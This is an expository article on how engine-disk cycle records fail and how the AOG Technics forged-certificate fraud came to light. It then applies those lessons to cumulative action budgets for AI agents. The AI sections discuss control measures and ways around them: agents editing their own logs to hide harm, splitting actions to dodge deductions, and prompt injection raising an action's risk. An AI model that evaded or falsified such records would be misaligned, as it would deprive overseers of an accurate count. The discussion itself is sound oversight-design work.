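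A reissued document can cause the same confusion as an overwritten one. The issuer should state which sheet the new one replaces, and the old sheet should stay in the file, marked as superseded. A handwritten correction on one copy doesn't correct the others, so the letter has to reach everyone known to have received the original. If C had planned to fly the disk for another 1,300 cycles before the next shop visit, it would now have to remove the disk at least 152 cycles sooner.

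### What an incident clearance statement proves

A buyer may also want to know whether an accident has damaged the disk, which cycle records don't show. Around 1998, buyers of engines and engine parts began to ask for a non-incident statement, in which an operator declared that nothing unusual had happened. The word "incident" caused problems because its international definition covers events that could affect safety, and regulators interpret it in different ways. A seller might be unable to sign because of an event that had not affected the engine.

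IATA and the Aviation Working Group, which represents aircraft lessors and manufacturers, replaced it in 2014 with the incident clearance statement. According to IATA, the new statement is meant to declare that the aircraft, engine or part is acceptable for continued use, rather than to focus on whether an accident or incident happened. The signatory confirms that, whatever happened, an approved maintenance organisation has re-established airworthiness under the applicable rules and instructions. A second paragraph of the statement covers parts from military sources and from state aircraft, such as police or customs aircraft, because a civil regulator may not have overseen how these aircraft were maintained.

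The statement does not prove that there was no accident. A footnote in IATA's 2020 guidance makes this less clear by saying that the statement should highlight any incident or accident involving the aircraft and any resulting damage to the part. A reviewer who relied on the footnote might assume that if the statement mentions no incident or accident, none occurred, but the standard wording does not guarantee that.

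The statement also doesn't prove that the cycle count is right or that this particular disk is free of cracks. It usually covers a whole aircraft or engine, and the law doesn't require it. IATA states that it adds nothing to a part's airworthiness, which only the release certificate can establish. In slides, Markou of IATA calls it a "transition form" between the old statement and the authorised release certificate, apparently in the hope that buyers will eventually accept the certificate alone.

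When the reviewer knows of a specific event, such as an engine running faster than its permitted speed, the shop's work order should mention it. The findings should show that the shop carried out the inspection the manufacturer requires after such an event. A release certificate for a routine visit may not be enough, because the shop may have inspected the disk without knowing about the event.

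## Forged certificates: the AOG Technics case

A reviewer checking a disk's file can catch a wrong total or a missing operator, but usually has to assume that the papers are genuine. AOG Technics, a small London parts broker, exploited that assumption. According to the judge who sentenced its director (Picken, 2026, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Picken*), the company sold 60,234 engine parts with forged authorised release certificates between January 2019 and July 2023, for about £6.9 million.

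Most of the parts were for the CFM56, which powers many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. CFM International, a joint venture of the French company Safran and General Electric (GE), makes the engine. No disks are known to be among the parts, but a loose disk normally comes with the same kind of certificate, and its buyer has the same difficulty telling a real certificate from a forged one.

### Certificates from a home computer

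AOG's director, Jose Zamora Yrala, had worked in the industry since 2011. He set up the company in 2015, though it did little business until 2019. AOG was a broker, so it bought and resold parts. A part without a manufacturer's certificate is harder to sell and worth less, so Zamora could profit just by forging the missing certificate.

At first he altered real certificates. Until March 2020, a technician at the Portuguese airline TAP emailed him copies of about 140, and he changed some details and sent them to customers with parts from other sources. In April 2020 he began making his own, using editable copies of Safran's forms and matching fonts from a Spanish graphic designer. Investigators later found 197 false certificates on his devices. Henrys, in *Former DJ jailed after selling £7 million of counterfeit aircraft parts*, reports more than 60,000 forged certificates, but that is the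 number of parts. If the 197 certificates were all he used, each covered about 300 parts on average.

Buyers might have wondered how such a small company was getting new parts from Safran, so Zamora forged 93 shipment memos that appeared to record AOG's purchases from the manufacturer, and at least 41 other forms about the parts' origin and condition. He also seems to have invented staff. Customers received emails from "David Stevens", a quality director, and others, but the only people on the payroll were Zamora, his then wife, her brother and the family's nanny. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, he ran the whole operation from his home office in Surrey.

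It is less clear what he was selling. Dubois reports in *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* that thousands of the parts were second-hand. Zamora admitted that AOG sometimes passed off parts as a manufacturer's own, but he claimed to have believed that all the parts were airworthy. Picken concluded that nobody could know whether they were, since no approved inspector had vouched for them. Headlines that called the parts "counterfeit" went further than the evidence, because some may have been genuine Safran parts with missing papers.

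### Why the forgeries passed inspection

When a part arrives, an inspector at the airline or repair shop typically checks that it looks sound and matches the order and the certificate. AOG's certificates had the right layout and named a real approved company, and the shipment memos agreed with them. But the same forger produced both, so their agreement was no better evidence than agreement among status sheets copied from one another.

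Small parts are especially hard to check. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that CFM described most of the parts involved as "non-serialized items like bolts, nuts, washers, dampers, seals and bushings". One certificate can cover a whole batch of such parts, so two buyers could hold copies of the same certificate and neither would have reason to be suspicious.

Safran was better placed to spot a forgery because the company that issues a certificate has to keep a copy and knows its own staff, orders and vocabulary.

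| Entry on the certificate | What the buyer could check | What the issuer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | That the form has one | Whether the signer works for the company |
| Order number | That it matches the other papers | Whether the company ever had such an order |
| Part name | That it describes the part | Whether the company normally uses that name |
| Tracking number | That the form has one | Whether the copy on file shows the same part and quantity |

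An unknown signature and fake purchase-order numbers exposed the forgeries that TAP sent in, according to Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Ordered To Provide Details Of Engine Parts Transactions*. The part name was a clue on forged US certificates for the CF6, another GE engine. Aviation Week's *FAA Notice Adds Details To AOG Technics Parts-Sale Scheme* reports that they listed a "bushing", whereas GE normally uses a longer name.

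A forger who alters a genuine certificate may leave the real tracking number on it, so the issuer may truthfully confirm that it used that number. The buyer also has to ask the issuer what the original certificate covered.

Both the seller and the buyers could treat checking as someone else's job. Zamora claimed he had understood that the parts would be checked again after he sold them. Picken answered that buyers were entitled to assume an approved inspector had already verified the parts. Picken's view of who was to blame is fair, but that assumption also explains how a false certificate could get through several companies without anyone contacting Safran.

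CFM found that even its own repair shops had taken in AOG parts, in four cases affecting 16 engines. In three of these cases, its suppliers did not know that the forms were false when they bought the parts. Safran, one of CFM's two parent companies, could have recognised the forgeries, but that could help the shops only if somebody compared the certificates with Safran's records.

### How TAP exposed the fraud

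TAP, whose technician had supplied the genuine certificates, became an AOG customer in April 2022. Over the next 14 months, its maintenance division bought 34,372 parts with forged Safran or GE certificates. From February 2023, TAP was discussing with CFM the correct configuration of some low-pressure turbine dampers that had come from the manufacturer. In June, TAP mentioned that it had received the same type of damper from AOG, in new condition and with a Safran certificate. TAP sent the details and was told that the person who had supposedly signed the certificate did not work for Safran.

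Other accounts differ. Henrys reports that a bolt from AOG would not fit, and the trade report *British aircraft parts dealer jailed for £7m fraud using fake documentation* describes an engineer struggling to fit a part. The judge's account is probably more reliable, since it gives dates for the exchanges. In all three accounts, someone questioned a part before anyone doubted the certificate. TAP had been installing AOG's parts for months, so its routine paperwork checks might never have exposed the fraud.

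Once TAP began asking questions, "David Stevens" told the airline it was "imperative" to return the dampers so that AOG could inspect them. TAP kept them in quarantine under its procedure for suspected unapproved parts. Returning them would have given the forger physical evidence. TAP also gave Safran a list of everything it had bought from AOG, with the certificates, and by 12 July Safran had confirmed that these certificates were forged too.

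TAP informed the UK's Civil Aviation Authority the next day. The British and European regulators issued public alerts on 4 August, about six weeks after TAP first sent CFM details of the suspicious certificate.

### Searching for the parts

In *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics*, EASA asked airlines, repair shops and distributors to search their records for parts from AOG, whether bought directly or through another seller. For each part, they were to ask the organisation named on the certificate whether it had issued that certificate. If it had not, EASA asked them to quarantine the part, or replace it if it was already installed.

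The search was harder for companies that had bought AOG parts from someone else. American Airlines had never dealt with AOG, so a search of its direct suppliers would not have turned up the name. Those suppliers had bought the parts and relied on the forged records. The airline eventually found 28 affected engines.

GE, Safran and CFM tried to trace the parts through AOG's records. They sued, and on 20 September 2023 the High Court in London gave AOG 14 days to disclose all its sales of GE and CFM engine parts since 2015, according to Quadrant Chambers' *High Court orders disclosure of sales of GE and CFM jet engine*. The order also covered the buyers, the certificates and AOG's own sources. But AOG's sales list could identify only the first buyer of each part. To find where a part went next, investigators needed that buyer's records, then those of each later buyer.

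The number of engines known to be affected kept rising as companies searched. Aviation Week reported 96 in September 2023 and later reported 16 in CFM's shops and 110 elsewhere, for a total of 126.

Replacing the parts cost far more than buying them had. AOG charged an average of about £115 a part, but a mechanic may have to take an engine off the wing to reach a washer. American put its costs at $29.2 million (over £21 million), including $15.9 million to lease 23 replacement engines and $11.8 million for repair labour and materials. TAP lost about €6.6 million, including €3 million from profitable work it turned away while dealing with the problem.

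The Serious Fraud Office put the total loss at £39.3 million. The defence argued that some of American Airlines' costs might overlap, but the estimate left out many companies. The companies that supplied figures accounted for only £4.38 million of AOG's sales.

Airlines bore these costs without knowing whether any of the parts were defective. In September 2023, EASA told Bloomberg News that it had no reports of problems resulting from the parts (*Crucial Jet-Engine Blades Among Bogus Parts Supplied by UK Firm*, 2023). The lack of reports didn't show that the parts would last as long as certified ones.

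### The sentence and the confiscation case

Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. On 23 February 2026, Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison and banned him from acting as a company director for eight years. The prison term was seven years less a third for the guilty plea.

The judge left compensation, confiscation and costs to a separate timetable, so the prison sentence did not settle how much of the money Zamora would have to give up. The Serious Fraud Office updated its case page, *AOG Technics Ltd* (2024), on the day of the sentence and described the proceeds-of-crime case as continuing. Those proceedings were expected later in 2026, according to the trade report. Portuguese authorities were still investigating other people, and three were in custody at the time of the sentence, according to Henrys.

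### Were any life-limited parts involved?

In October 2023, CFM repeated that AOG had supplied no life-limited parts, as far as it knew. The most critical parts reported were turbine blades, which EASA had confirmed a month earlier. More than two years later, Picken described AOG's stock as including blades, seals and bolts, but did not mention disks. CFM had a commercial interest in reassuring its customers, but nothing in the judge's account contradicts CFM's statement.

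The case is therefore direct evidence about forged origin and condition, but only indirect evidence about cycle counts. AOG came closest to falsifying a part's life when it sold used parts as new. Selling a used disk as new would reset its cycle count to zero, but this would be easier to expose because the manufacturer knows when it made the disk with that serial number.

A forger selling a worn disk would do better to keep the genuine birth document and lower one figure later in the file, as operator C did by accident in the earlier example. The 3,000 hidden cycles in the earlier price example would be worth about as much as 200 of AOG's average parts. The manufacturer might not be able to expose this forgery, because the flight logs belong to the airline that flew the disk. If that airline has gone bankrupt, the buyer may have no one to ask for them.

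### A theft of retired parts

A theft in January 2026 put life-limited parts at risk of being sold with false histories. Somebody posing as the contractor hired to destroy retired engine parts diverted 12 containers of them, according to EASA's *Theft of Turbofan Engine Parts before Mutilation*. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Theft of Turbofan Engine Parts before Mutilation* (2026) lists 625 stolen parts with serial numbers, some of them life-limited, and 9,740 without.

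EASA thought the thief might offer the parts for sale. The FAA's *Theft of Turbofan Engine Parts before Mutilation* (2026) warned that life-limited parts could be flown past their limits and fail, with fragments escaping from the engine. None of the three regulators' notices reports a stolen part on an aircraft.

To pass off a retired disk as usable, the seller would probably have to understate its cycles or give it another disk's serial number. Regulators have published the stolen serial numbers, so a buyer can now check a disk against them. The 9,740 parts without numbers are much harder to recognise. Spain's regulator reported the theft to EASA on 17 March, about seven weeks after it happened, so anyone offered a stolen disk in February had no list to check.

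### Confirming certificates with the issuer

Asking the issuer is the remedy with the best evidence behind it, because it is how AOG's fraud came to light. It would also have worked without checking every delivery. Suppose TAP had picked 1 in 20 of AOG's invoices at random and asked the issuer about the certificates. The chance of catching at least one of the 49 invoices with forged Safran or GE certificates would have been

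1 − 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.92,

or about 92 per cent. Across all its customers, AOG issued 211 invoices for parts with false certificates. If the customers had checked just 1 in 100 and shared what they found, the chance would still have been about 88 per cent. These figures assume that the issuer compares each certificate with its own records and answers correctly.

The buyer should not rely on the phone number or email address on the certificate, since a forger can change those too. The issuer may also be slow to reply. Manufacturers compete with traders by selling new parts, so they gain little by helping a trader's customers.

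Confirming a certificate with its issuer also doesn't show that it belongs to the parts in the box. A dishonest broker could buy 500 genuine bushings from Safran, sell them with their certificate, then sell 500 others with a copy of it. If both buyers asked Safran, it would tell them both that the certificate was genuine.

### Vetting the seller

Fortune (2023) reported that Safran's chief executive found it "a bit strange" that a "phantom company" could supply parts with false documents. The British, European and US rules that Picken describes require approval for companies that make, modify, maintain or repair parts, but this requirement does not cover a broker that only buys and sells them.

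Accreditation would subject brokers to an outside audit of their staff, premises and records. AOG would have had trouble producing its quality director for an auditor. But the judge accepted that its business was originally legitimate, so it might have passed an early audit and kept its accreditation for some time. Approved organisations can also have dishonest staff, as the case of TAP's technician showed.

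American Airlines and CFM would also have needed to audit beyond their direct suppliers, because those suppliers had themselves accepted forged papers. A useful audit would pick a few of a supplier's sales and trace each part back to the company that issued its certificate.

The Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition, which manufacturers and airlines formed after the fraud, published recommendations in 2024, but it can't compel brokers to follow them. In its June 2026 bulletin on the stolen parts, the FAA referred companies to its existing criteria for evaluating suppliers and inspecting deliveries, and said its recommendations were not mandatory.

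### Digital signatures and shared registers

Zamora had searched the web on his phone for a way to hide changes to a PDF. A digital signature would make such changes easy to detect. The issuer's software uses a secret key to calculate a code from the whole document, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If even one digit in the document changes, the check fails.

Digital signatures prevent forgery only if the buyer gets the public key from a trustworthy source. Otherwise, a forger could sign a certificate with his own key and claim that the key was Safran's. Buyers would also have to reject unsigned certificates, which isn't practical for a disk whose papers date from 15 years ago. A forger can therefore still use fake paper certificates until those older disks are retired.

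As long as the secret key has not leaked, a valid digital signature proves who issued a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. If operator C had signed its status sheet digitally, the signature would have been valid and the count would still have been 272 cycles too low.

A signature also doesn't prove that a document belongs to the disk it comes with. If somebody marks a younger disk's serial number on a worn-out one, the younger disk's signed file will pass every digital check. A mechanic or the manufacturer would have to notice something wrong with the disk itself, such as a mark in the wrong style or signs of a repair that the file doesn't mention.

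A shared register could catch some of the reuse that signatures don't detect. If it recorded the quantity on each certificate and every later sale, it could reject the 501st bushing sold under a certificate for 500. For disks, it could hold one entry per serial number, with the current owner, the latest cycle count and whether the disk had been retired. A regulator could flag a stolen disk once, and every later buyer would see the warning.

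The register would work only if owners reported their sales and removals, and some traders would object to revealing their stock and customers to competitors. An authorized operator could also enter a false count, which would stand unless someone compared it with the flight logs.

IATA's electronic history sheet is voluntary. In its June 2026 bulletin, the FAA advised buyers to verify each part's chain of custody themselves and to compare serial numbers with the lists attached to EASA's alert. It did not direct them to any central register.

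## Designing the record for an AI action budget

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending emails, making payments or changing files. One safeguard is to assess each action before the agent takes it and block any that looks too risky. An action budget would also cap the total number, or total assessed risk, of the actions the agent may take. As with a disk's cycle limit, whoever enforces the cap has to know how much of it has already been used.

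An AI action budget can be worth having even if every action passes its own check, because small permitted risks add up. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested checks on individual actions in a simulated game of up to 25 moves, where a move that earned too high a reward set off an explosion. One version of the check used the true risk of every move and blocked moves whose risk was above a threshold. A low threshold prevented nearly all explosions, but explosions were frequent at a threshold of 0.1. If every move carried a risk of 0.1, the chance of an explosion within 25 moves would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent.

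*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to office work. An agent is about to send an outside service some text based on two messages. A classifier estimates a 0.45 chance that the first message mentions a protected company and a 0.25 chance that the second does. Each figure is under a limit of 0.50, but the chance that at least one message mentions the company could be as high as 0.70.

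Some control systems keep totals, though often only for a short time. *RATION* (2026) describes one that can limit an agent to $200 per transfer and three emails per task. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day could therefore send 3,000 emails a day without breaking the limit.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets one threshold for each answer an AI system releases and another for the added risk over its whole period of use. The second threshold is a standard for judging the system and doesn't provide the running balance that an action budget needs.

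### Adding up small risks

The usual tool for a total of this kind is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. For n actions,

P(at least one causes harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

where p₁ is an upper limit on the probability that the first action causes harm, p₂ is the limit for the second, and so on. The risks don't have to be independent. If they all come from one hidden fault, the true total may be far below the sum, but it can't be above it. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) uses the same inequality to divide a limit on total risk among the separate constraints in a plan, and compares this to allocating any other scarce resource.

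Each limit must hold given everything that has happened before the agent takes the action. Suppose an email agent causes harm once in 10 million actions on average, and an attacker then plants an instruction in a document it reads. The risk of the next action may now be 1 in 100, and adding another 0.0000001 to the record would understate the risk. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on agents that might complete a dangerous task in stages, states this condition explicitly. The paper's guarantee covers a process that adapts as it goes only if the chance of success at each stage stays under a cap, whatever happened earlier.

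The condition is hard to meet because an agent, or someone attacking it, may look for actions whose risk the check underestimates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that an AI system used as a check should be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so that the agent can't easily get round it. In their calculation, Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't change the tools' failure rates.

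Even without an attacker, it takes a lot of evidence to show that a failure rate is very small. Solko-Breslin and colleagues run a tool on cases with known answers and use the upper end of a confidence interval as the limit on its failure rate. Supporting a limit of 0.0000001 at 95 per cent confidence with that method would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

### Fifty deployments and one budget

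Suppose a developer accepts a total risk of 0.001 that an AI system causes a serious accident, and has somehow established that no single action carries a risk above 0.0000001. The budget is then

0.001 ÷ 0.0000001 = 10,000 actions.

The developer runs the model in 50 deployments, each a separate installation with its own users, tools and records.

| Arrangement | Actions taken | Bound on total risk |
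|---|---|---|
| One accurate shared count | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Each deployment believes the whole budget is its own | 500,000 | 0.05 |
| Each deployment has a quota of 200 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| One shared count that misses 5% of actions | about 10,526 | about 0.00105 |

Giving each of the 50 deployments its own copy of the budget raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. Someone would have to compare all 50 logs to notice this, because each would list 10,000 permitted actions under a limit of 10,000.

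Missed entries do far less harm here than duplicated budgets, because the shared count would have to miss 98 per cent of actions to let through as many.

That comparison assumes the missed actions are like the rest. If they escaped the count because they also bypassed the check, nobody has limited their risk. At a risk of 0.00001 each, the 526 missed actions would add about 0.005, which is five times the whole budget. An occasional dropped entry therefore matters less than a second route to the outside world, such as a password that lets the agent act without going through the counter.

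### What the record must contain

The record needs a stable identifier for whatever it meters. A disk has a serial number, but the choice is less obvious for an AI system. If the developer numbers each deployment, starting another one creates a fresh budget. A code calculated from the model's files has the same problem, because even slight retraining changes it. It is safer to number the budget itself and link every deployment that draws on it to that number.

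The starting entry is the equivalent of a part's birth document. It should give the total allowed, the kind of harm the total covers, the assumed risk of each kind of action, the model version and tools for which that assumption holds, and the person who approved it. The count starts at zero only if the system hasn't acted yet. Tests on live systems count against the budget, much as a ferry flight adds to a disk's cycle count before the disk reaches its first airline.

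After that, the record needs one entry per action, so someone has to define what counts as an action. The parachute planes had a similar problem, because one engine start could cover several flights. An agent might take one step to run a script that sends 1,000 emails. If each email could do the harm the budget is meant to limit, that step must count as 1,000 actions.

An agent could also split a large action into small ones. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, sorts actions into seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders, and deducts the price of riskier ones from a reserve. The line between small and large payments doesn't move as the reserve changes, so a large refund still counts as large when the reserve is full. But payments below the line use none of the reserve. Unless another rule links them, an agent might make 50 payments of $1,000 without the deduction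 that one payment of $50,000 would bring. Chen cites a companion paper for a result on splitting.

The record can be corrected the way an engine disk's file should be, by adding a new signed entry beside the old one. An append-only log suits this well because nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. A signed correction can still be false, so anyone who lowers the total should have to produce outside evidence, such as the email provider's log.

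If part of the history is missing, the safe default is to count the most actions the system could have taken. If the log is lost for a deployment with a quota of 200 actions, counting the whole quota uses 2 per cent of the budget. A deployment that draws on a shared pool is harder to deal with. If it can take ten actions a minute, it could have taken 1,800 during a three-hour gap in the log.

The designers also have to decide in advance what happens when the budget runs out. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and warn that the threshold needs separate analysis when withholding isn't cautious. For agents, they call for a conservative default action. Chen's defaults include drafting a large payment for a person to approve, or showing what a change to a database would do without making it. Stopping abruptly can be dangerous, since an agent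 halfway through moving a database might leave neither copy usable. Before starting a task, the agent should have enough budget to reach a safe stopping point.

### Reserving budget before acting

An airline can add a flight to a disk's total after landing, because the disk can't begin another flight in the meantime. But 50 AI deployments that share a budget can all act at the same time. If 10 actions remain and every deployment reads that figure before any of them updates it, all 50 may go ahead. The system that keeps the count therefore has to deduct each action before it happens.

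*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how agents can exceed a shared budget even when each step looks reasonable at the time. A coordinating program has permission for two payments and assigns one each to agents A and B. B makes its payment. A reserves its unit of budget and sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator eventually assumes A has failed and takes the unit back. B spends it, and then A's original payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments with permission for two.

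Waiting longer wouldn't help, because a payment that never happened looks the same to the coordinator as one whose reply is late. Zhu and Wang keep the unit reserved until the payment service confirms the payment or proves that it hasn't happened and no longer can. If neither answer comes, the unit permanently counts as used. A retry carries the same identifier as the first attempt, so the service makes the payment once and the record counts it once.

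This caution makes some of the budget unusable. In the invented case, if 1 per cent of actions were recorded with an unknown result but never happened, the system would lose about 100 of its 10,000 actions. That is a small loss compared with the harm of handing out the same action twice.

When it isn't known beforehand how much of the budget an action will use, Zhu and Wang's method reserves the maximum and returns what wasn't used afterwards. They checked the method with formal models and by deliberately crashing a pair of database processes, and the budget was never exceeded in any sequence they evaluated. They did not test it in a commercial system. The method also depends on every metered action passing through a gateway, a program the agent can't bypass.

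### Copies, new versions and new operators

Anyone with a model's files can copy them, but the copy should start with no budget. It can act only after an existing holder transfers part of a share to it, which reduces the holder's share. When two deployments merge, their shares add up only if they were separate to begin with.

A backup also copies the action balance, so restoring it can return actions that were already used. Suppose a deployment saves a backup with 200 actions left, takes 150, then crashes and restarts from the backup. Its balance is 200 again, so it could take 350 in all. To guard against outdated holders, Zhu and Wang give each new holder of a share a higher number, and the gateway refuses new requests that carry an old one. A restarted deployment would likewise need a new number and a balance taken from the gateway's records, not the backup.

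A new version of the model needs to be treated like a new thrust rating. Suppose the system has taken 6,000 actions, each with a risk limit of 0.0000001. It has used 0.0006 of its risk budget of 0.001, leaving 0.0004. If the new version's limit is 0.0000002 per action, the remaining budget allows 2,000 more actions. Carrying over the 4,000 actions that remained under the old limit would bring the total risk to 0.0014. If the developer started every monthly version with a full budget, the bound for a year would be 0.012.

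Versions can also use the budget at different rates. When Chen ran three models on the same database task under the same rules, the models proposed different numbers of actions after a refusal.

Past actions may need a new price as well, just as a directive can lower a disk's limit after the flights have taken place. Suppose 1,000 of those 6,000 actions were payments, and an investigation later puts the risk of a payment at 0.000001. The system has then used

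5,000 × 0.0000001 + 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.0015,

so it is already over its limit. The developer could not work this out from the bare total of 6,000, so each entry should record the kind of action and the model version.

When a budget moves to another operator, the opening balance should equal the previous operator's closing balance. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, the sender deducts the amount first, and neither operator may spend it until a single shared entry marks the transfer as accepted or cancelled. This prevents a lost message from leaving both operators with the same 3,000 actions, though it can still delay the transfer.

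### A central counter, quotas or later reconciliation

There are three obvious ways to keep the shared count.

| Design | Delay before each action | During an outage | Possible overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter | A message to the counter and back | Every deployment stops | None, if the counter reserves first |
| Preallocated quotas | None | Each deployment continues until its quota runs out | None, if the quotas add up to no more than the total |
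| Later reconciliation | None | Every deployment continues | Up to all the actions since the last comparison |

The central counter is the simplest design to understand and wastes the least budget, but it is vulnerable to outages. During an outage, operators will be tempted to let deployments continue without it. If they do, the system works like one that reconciles counts later.

Reconciling copies of the record later can also hide an overrun. Zhu and Wang describe two copies that lose contact when one unit remains. Each copy allows one action and sets its balance to zero. When they reconnect, both show zero, which looks correct, although the system has taken two actions. Comparing lists of individual actions would expose the error, but too late to prevent it. If the 50 deployments take 100 actions each a day and compare totals at midnight, a count of 9,900 one night could be 14,900 the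 next. Such an overrun may be acceptable for money, which can sometimes be repaid, but a risk to other people can't be undone once they have been exposed to it.

Database designers have used quotas for this problem for years. In an example from *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015), one copy of a database starts with a quota of 30 units, transfers 10 to each of two other copies, and uses 5. It can use its remaining 5 without contacting the other copies, but after that it has to reject further requests.

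Quotas waste budget when work is uneven. If ten of the 50 deployments do all the work, they stop after 2,000 actions between them and the other 8,000 go unused. Zhu and Wang prove that some waste of this kind is unavoidable, because if deployments that have lost contact can all use the same unallocated unit, two of them might spend it.

For the invented case, a mixture is probably best. Each deployment could get 100 actions in advance, and a central counter could hold the other 5,000 to top up the busy ones. In an outage, every deployment could still use the actions it had left, and the total could not pass 10,000.

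### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy already relies on a cumulative budget. It adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) measures how much the results can reveal. For ε = 0.1, the maximum factor is about 1.1. Under the simplest rule, the ε values of successive queries add up, so ten queries at ε = 0.1 use 1.0 in total and the maximum factor rises to about 2.7.

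*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) distinguishes two tools for an analyst who chooses each query, and how much privacy loss to allow for it, after seeing earlier results. An odometer keeps a running total of the privacy loss, while a filter stops the analysis before the total exceeds a budget fixed in advance. An action budget is a filter. According to *DDUO* (2021), simply adding up the losses gives the same bound whether or not the choices depend on earlier results, though more refined formulas give a slightly looser bound when they do. The union bound also needs no correction for such choices, as long as each limit holds given the history.

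When each party has its own budget, the combined total can grow too large. This was a problem in the original design of the Attribution API, a draft web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for measuring whether people who see an advertisement go on to buy. The user's browser held a separate privacy budget for each advertiser, renewed each period, such as a week. If advertisers pooled their results, their privacy losses would add up. With 50 advertisers and a budget of 1 each, the total could reach at least 50, which gives no meaningful protection.

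*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that the separate guarantees can fail even if nobody pools anything. A news site may show an advertisement for shoes or hats depending on the shops' bids, which the shops base on earlier measurements. The shoe shop's new data therefore partly reflect what the hat shop learned, so the shoe shop can find out more about a person than its own budget permits.

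Adding a shared cap to the separate budgets doesn't restore the guarantee for each advertiser, because whether the browser answers one advertiser then depends on what the others have asked. With or without the cap, the guarantee for a single advertiser can weaken in proportion to the number of advertisers.

Tholoniat and colleagues therefore recommend one guarantee that covers all advertisers together. An attacker could then set up many fake websites and drain the shared budget, leaving honest advertisers with no results. To prevent this, the researchers give quotas to the sites that show advertisements and the sites that sell things, and limit how many quotas a single user action can draw on. The W3C draft has adopted this method.

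A faulty or hijacked deployment could use up a shared action budget in the same way and stop the other 49. With quotas of 200, it could use only 2 per cent of the total. The advertising case also suggests that separate action budgets are hard to justify when deployments affect one another. If one agent's output becomes another's input, risk estimates made for each agent alone may no longer be valid.

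Privacy accounting has an advantage over an action budget because its designers choose how much noise to add and can therefore calculate ε for each query. The risk of an email or a payment has to be estimated, and adding the estimates correctly won't fix errors in them.

### How far the engine comparison holds

The comparison is useful because the engine trade has long experience of how a cumulative count goes wrong when many parties keep it. The total inherited at Moruya was wrong, and other operators had the wrong limit or missing records. An operator who inherits an AI system could make all of these errors. Buyers of disks have also demanded too much, asking for documents that contain no information about cycles. An action budget's record should therefore contain only what helps to establish the total, the identity, or how much of the budget an action uses.

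A disk can be in only one engine at a time, so two airlines can't use the same remaining cycle even if their paperwork is bad. The comparison with an AI action budget is misleading in this respect, because any number of copies of a model can run at once and only the counting system stops them from using the same remaining actions.

A disk also carries physical evidence of its use. Inspectors can look for cracks, and if a disk breaks, investigators may be able to count striations, fine ridges that successive flights leave on the fracture surface. A model doesn't wear out from taking actions, so if its log disappears, nobody can recover the count by examining its files. The only independent evidence is in the records of the services it used.

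A disk's last permitted flight is more dangerous than its first because of the flights in between, but an AI system does not wear, so its ten-thousandth action may be no riskier than its first. The budget is therefore a decision, made in advance, about how much risk to accept over a whole period, not a measure of the model's condition. Deciding one action at a time would not limit the total. After 9,999 actions without harm, their risk is gone and one more adds only 0.0000001, but the same reasoning would justify every action after that. When the budget runs out, the developer may reasonably grant another, but should add the two together and decide whether the sum is acceptable.

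An engine disk can't edit its own log, although its owner can, but an AI agent with write access to its record could edit it directly. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues distinguishes between harm that occurs and harm that is recorded. As long as the recording works, the two match, so an AI system that learns from the record has no evidence about which of them it should avoid. It might then cause harm and keep it off the record. The paper suggests treating interference with the record as itself a harm. It would be more dependable to keep the log and its signing keys where the agent can't reach them, and to compare the log regularly with those of outside services.

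The engine comparison helps least with setting the budget's limit. Manufacturers can base a disk's limit on fatigue tests, but an attacker, unlike fatigue, would search for the weakest point in a safety check. The invented budget assumes a risk of 0.0000001 per action, which an accident-free record would do little to confirm. After 10,000 actions without an accident, the statistical method described earlier would give an upper bound of about 0.0003 per action, some 3,000 times the assumed risk.

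## What present AI logs and identifiers can support

With the records available in late 2026, one company could probably keep a shared action budget for deployments it runs itself, as long as every action passes through software it controls. Several companies would need new agreements about who keeps the total. Nobody can count the actions of every copy of a model whose files are public.

### Identifying the system that acted

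*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an identifier, much as each aircraft has a tail number. An instance is roughly one user's chat session. One part of the identifier would name the system and the other the instance. The company running the system could attach information such as safety documents, past incidents, and links to any instances that this one created or came from.

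Existing identifiers don't reliably track one agent across services. A user account separates one customer's activity from another's, but a customer may run many agents. An access key identifies the user or device that sent a request to a hotel-booking service, but the same agent may have a different key at the next service. An agent can also send its system's name with each request, but an impostor can send the same name. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) points out that a local identifier may mean nothing outside the domain that uses it, unless somebody maps it to a global one.

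Some of the rules Chan and colleagues suggest would suit an action budget. A saved session would keep its identifier when the user reloads it. If a user split a conversation into two branches, each branch would get its own identifier, linked to the original conversation. A retrained version of the system would get a new system identifier, linked to the old one. Whoever keeps the budget could follow these links to find the balance each copy should draw on.

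A user could break the link by pasting an old conversation into a new session. The company could search for similar conversations, but it would have to read more of what its users write. If every copy starts with no budget, as suggested earlier, a copy without a link has none to use.

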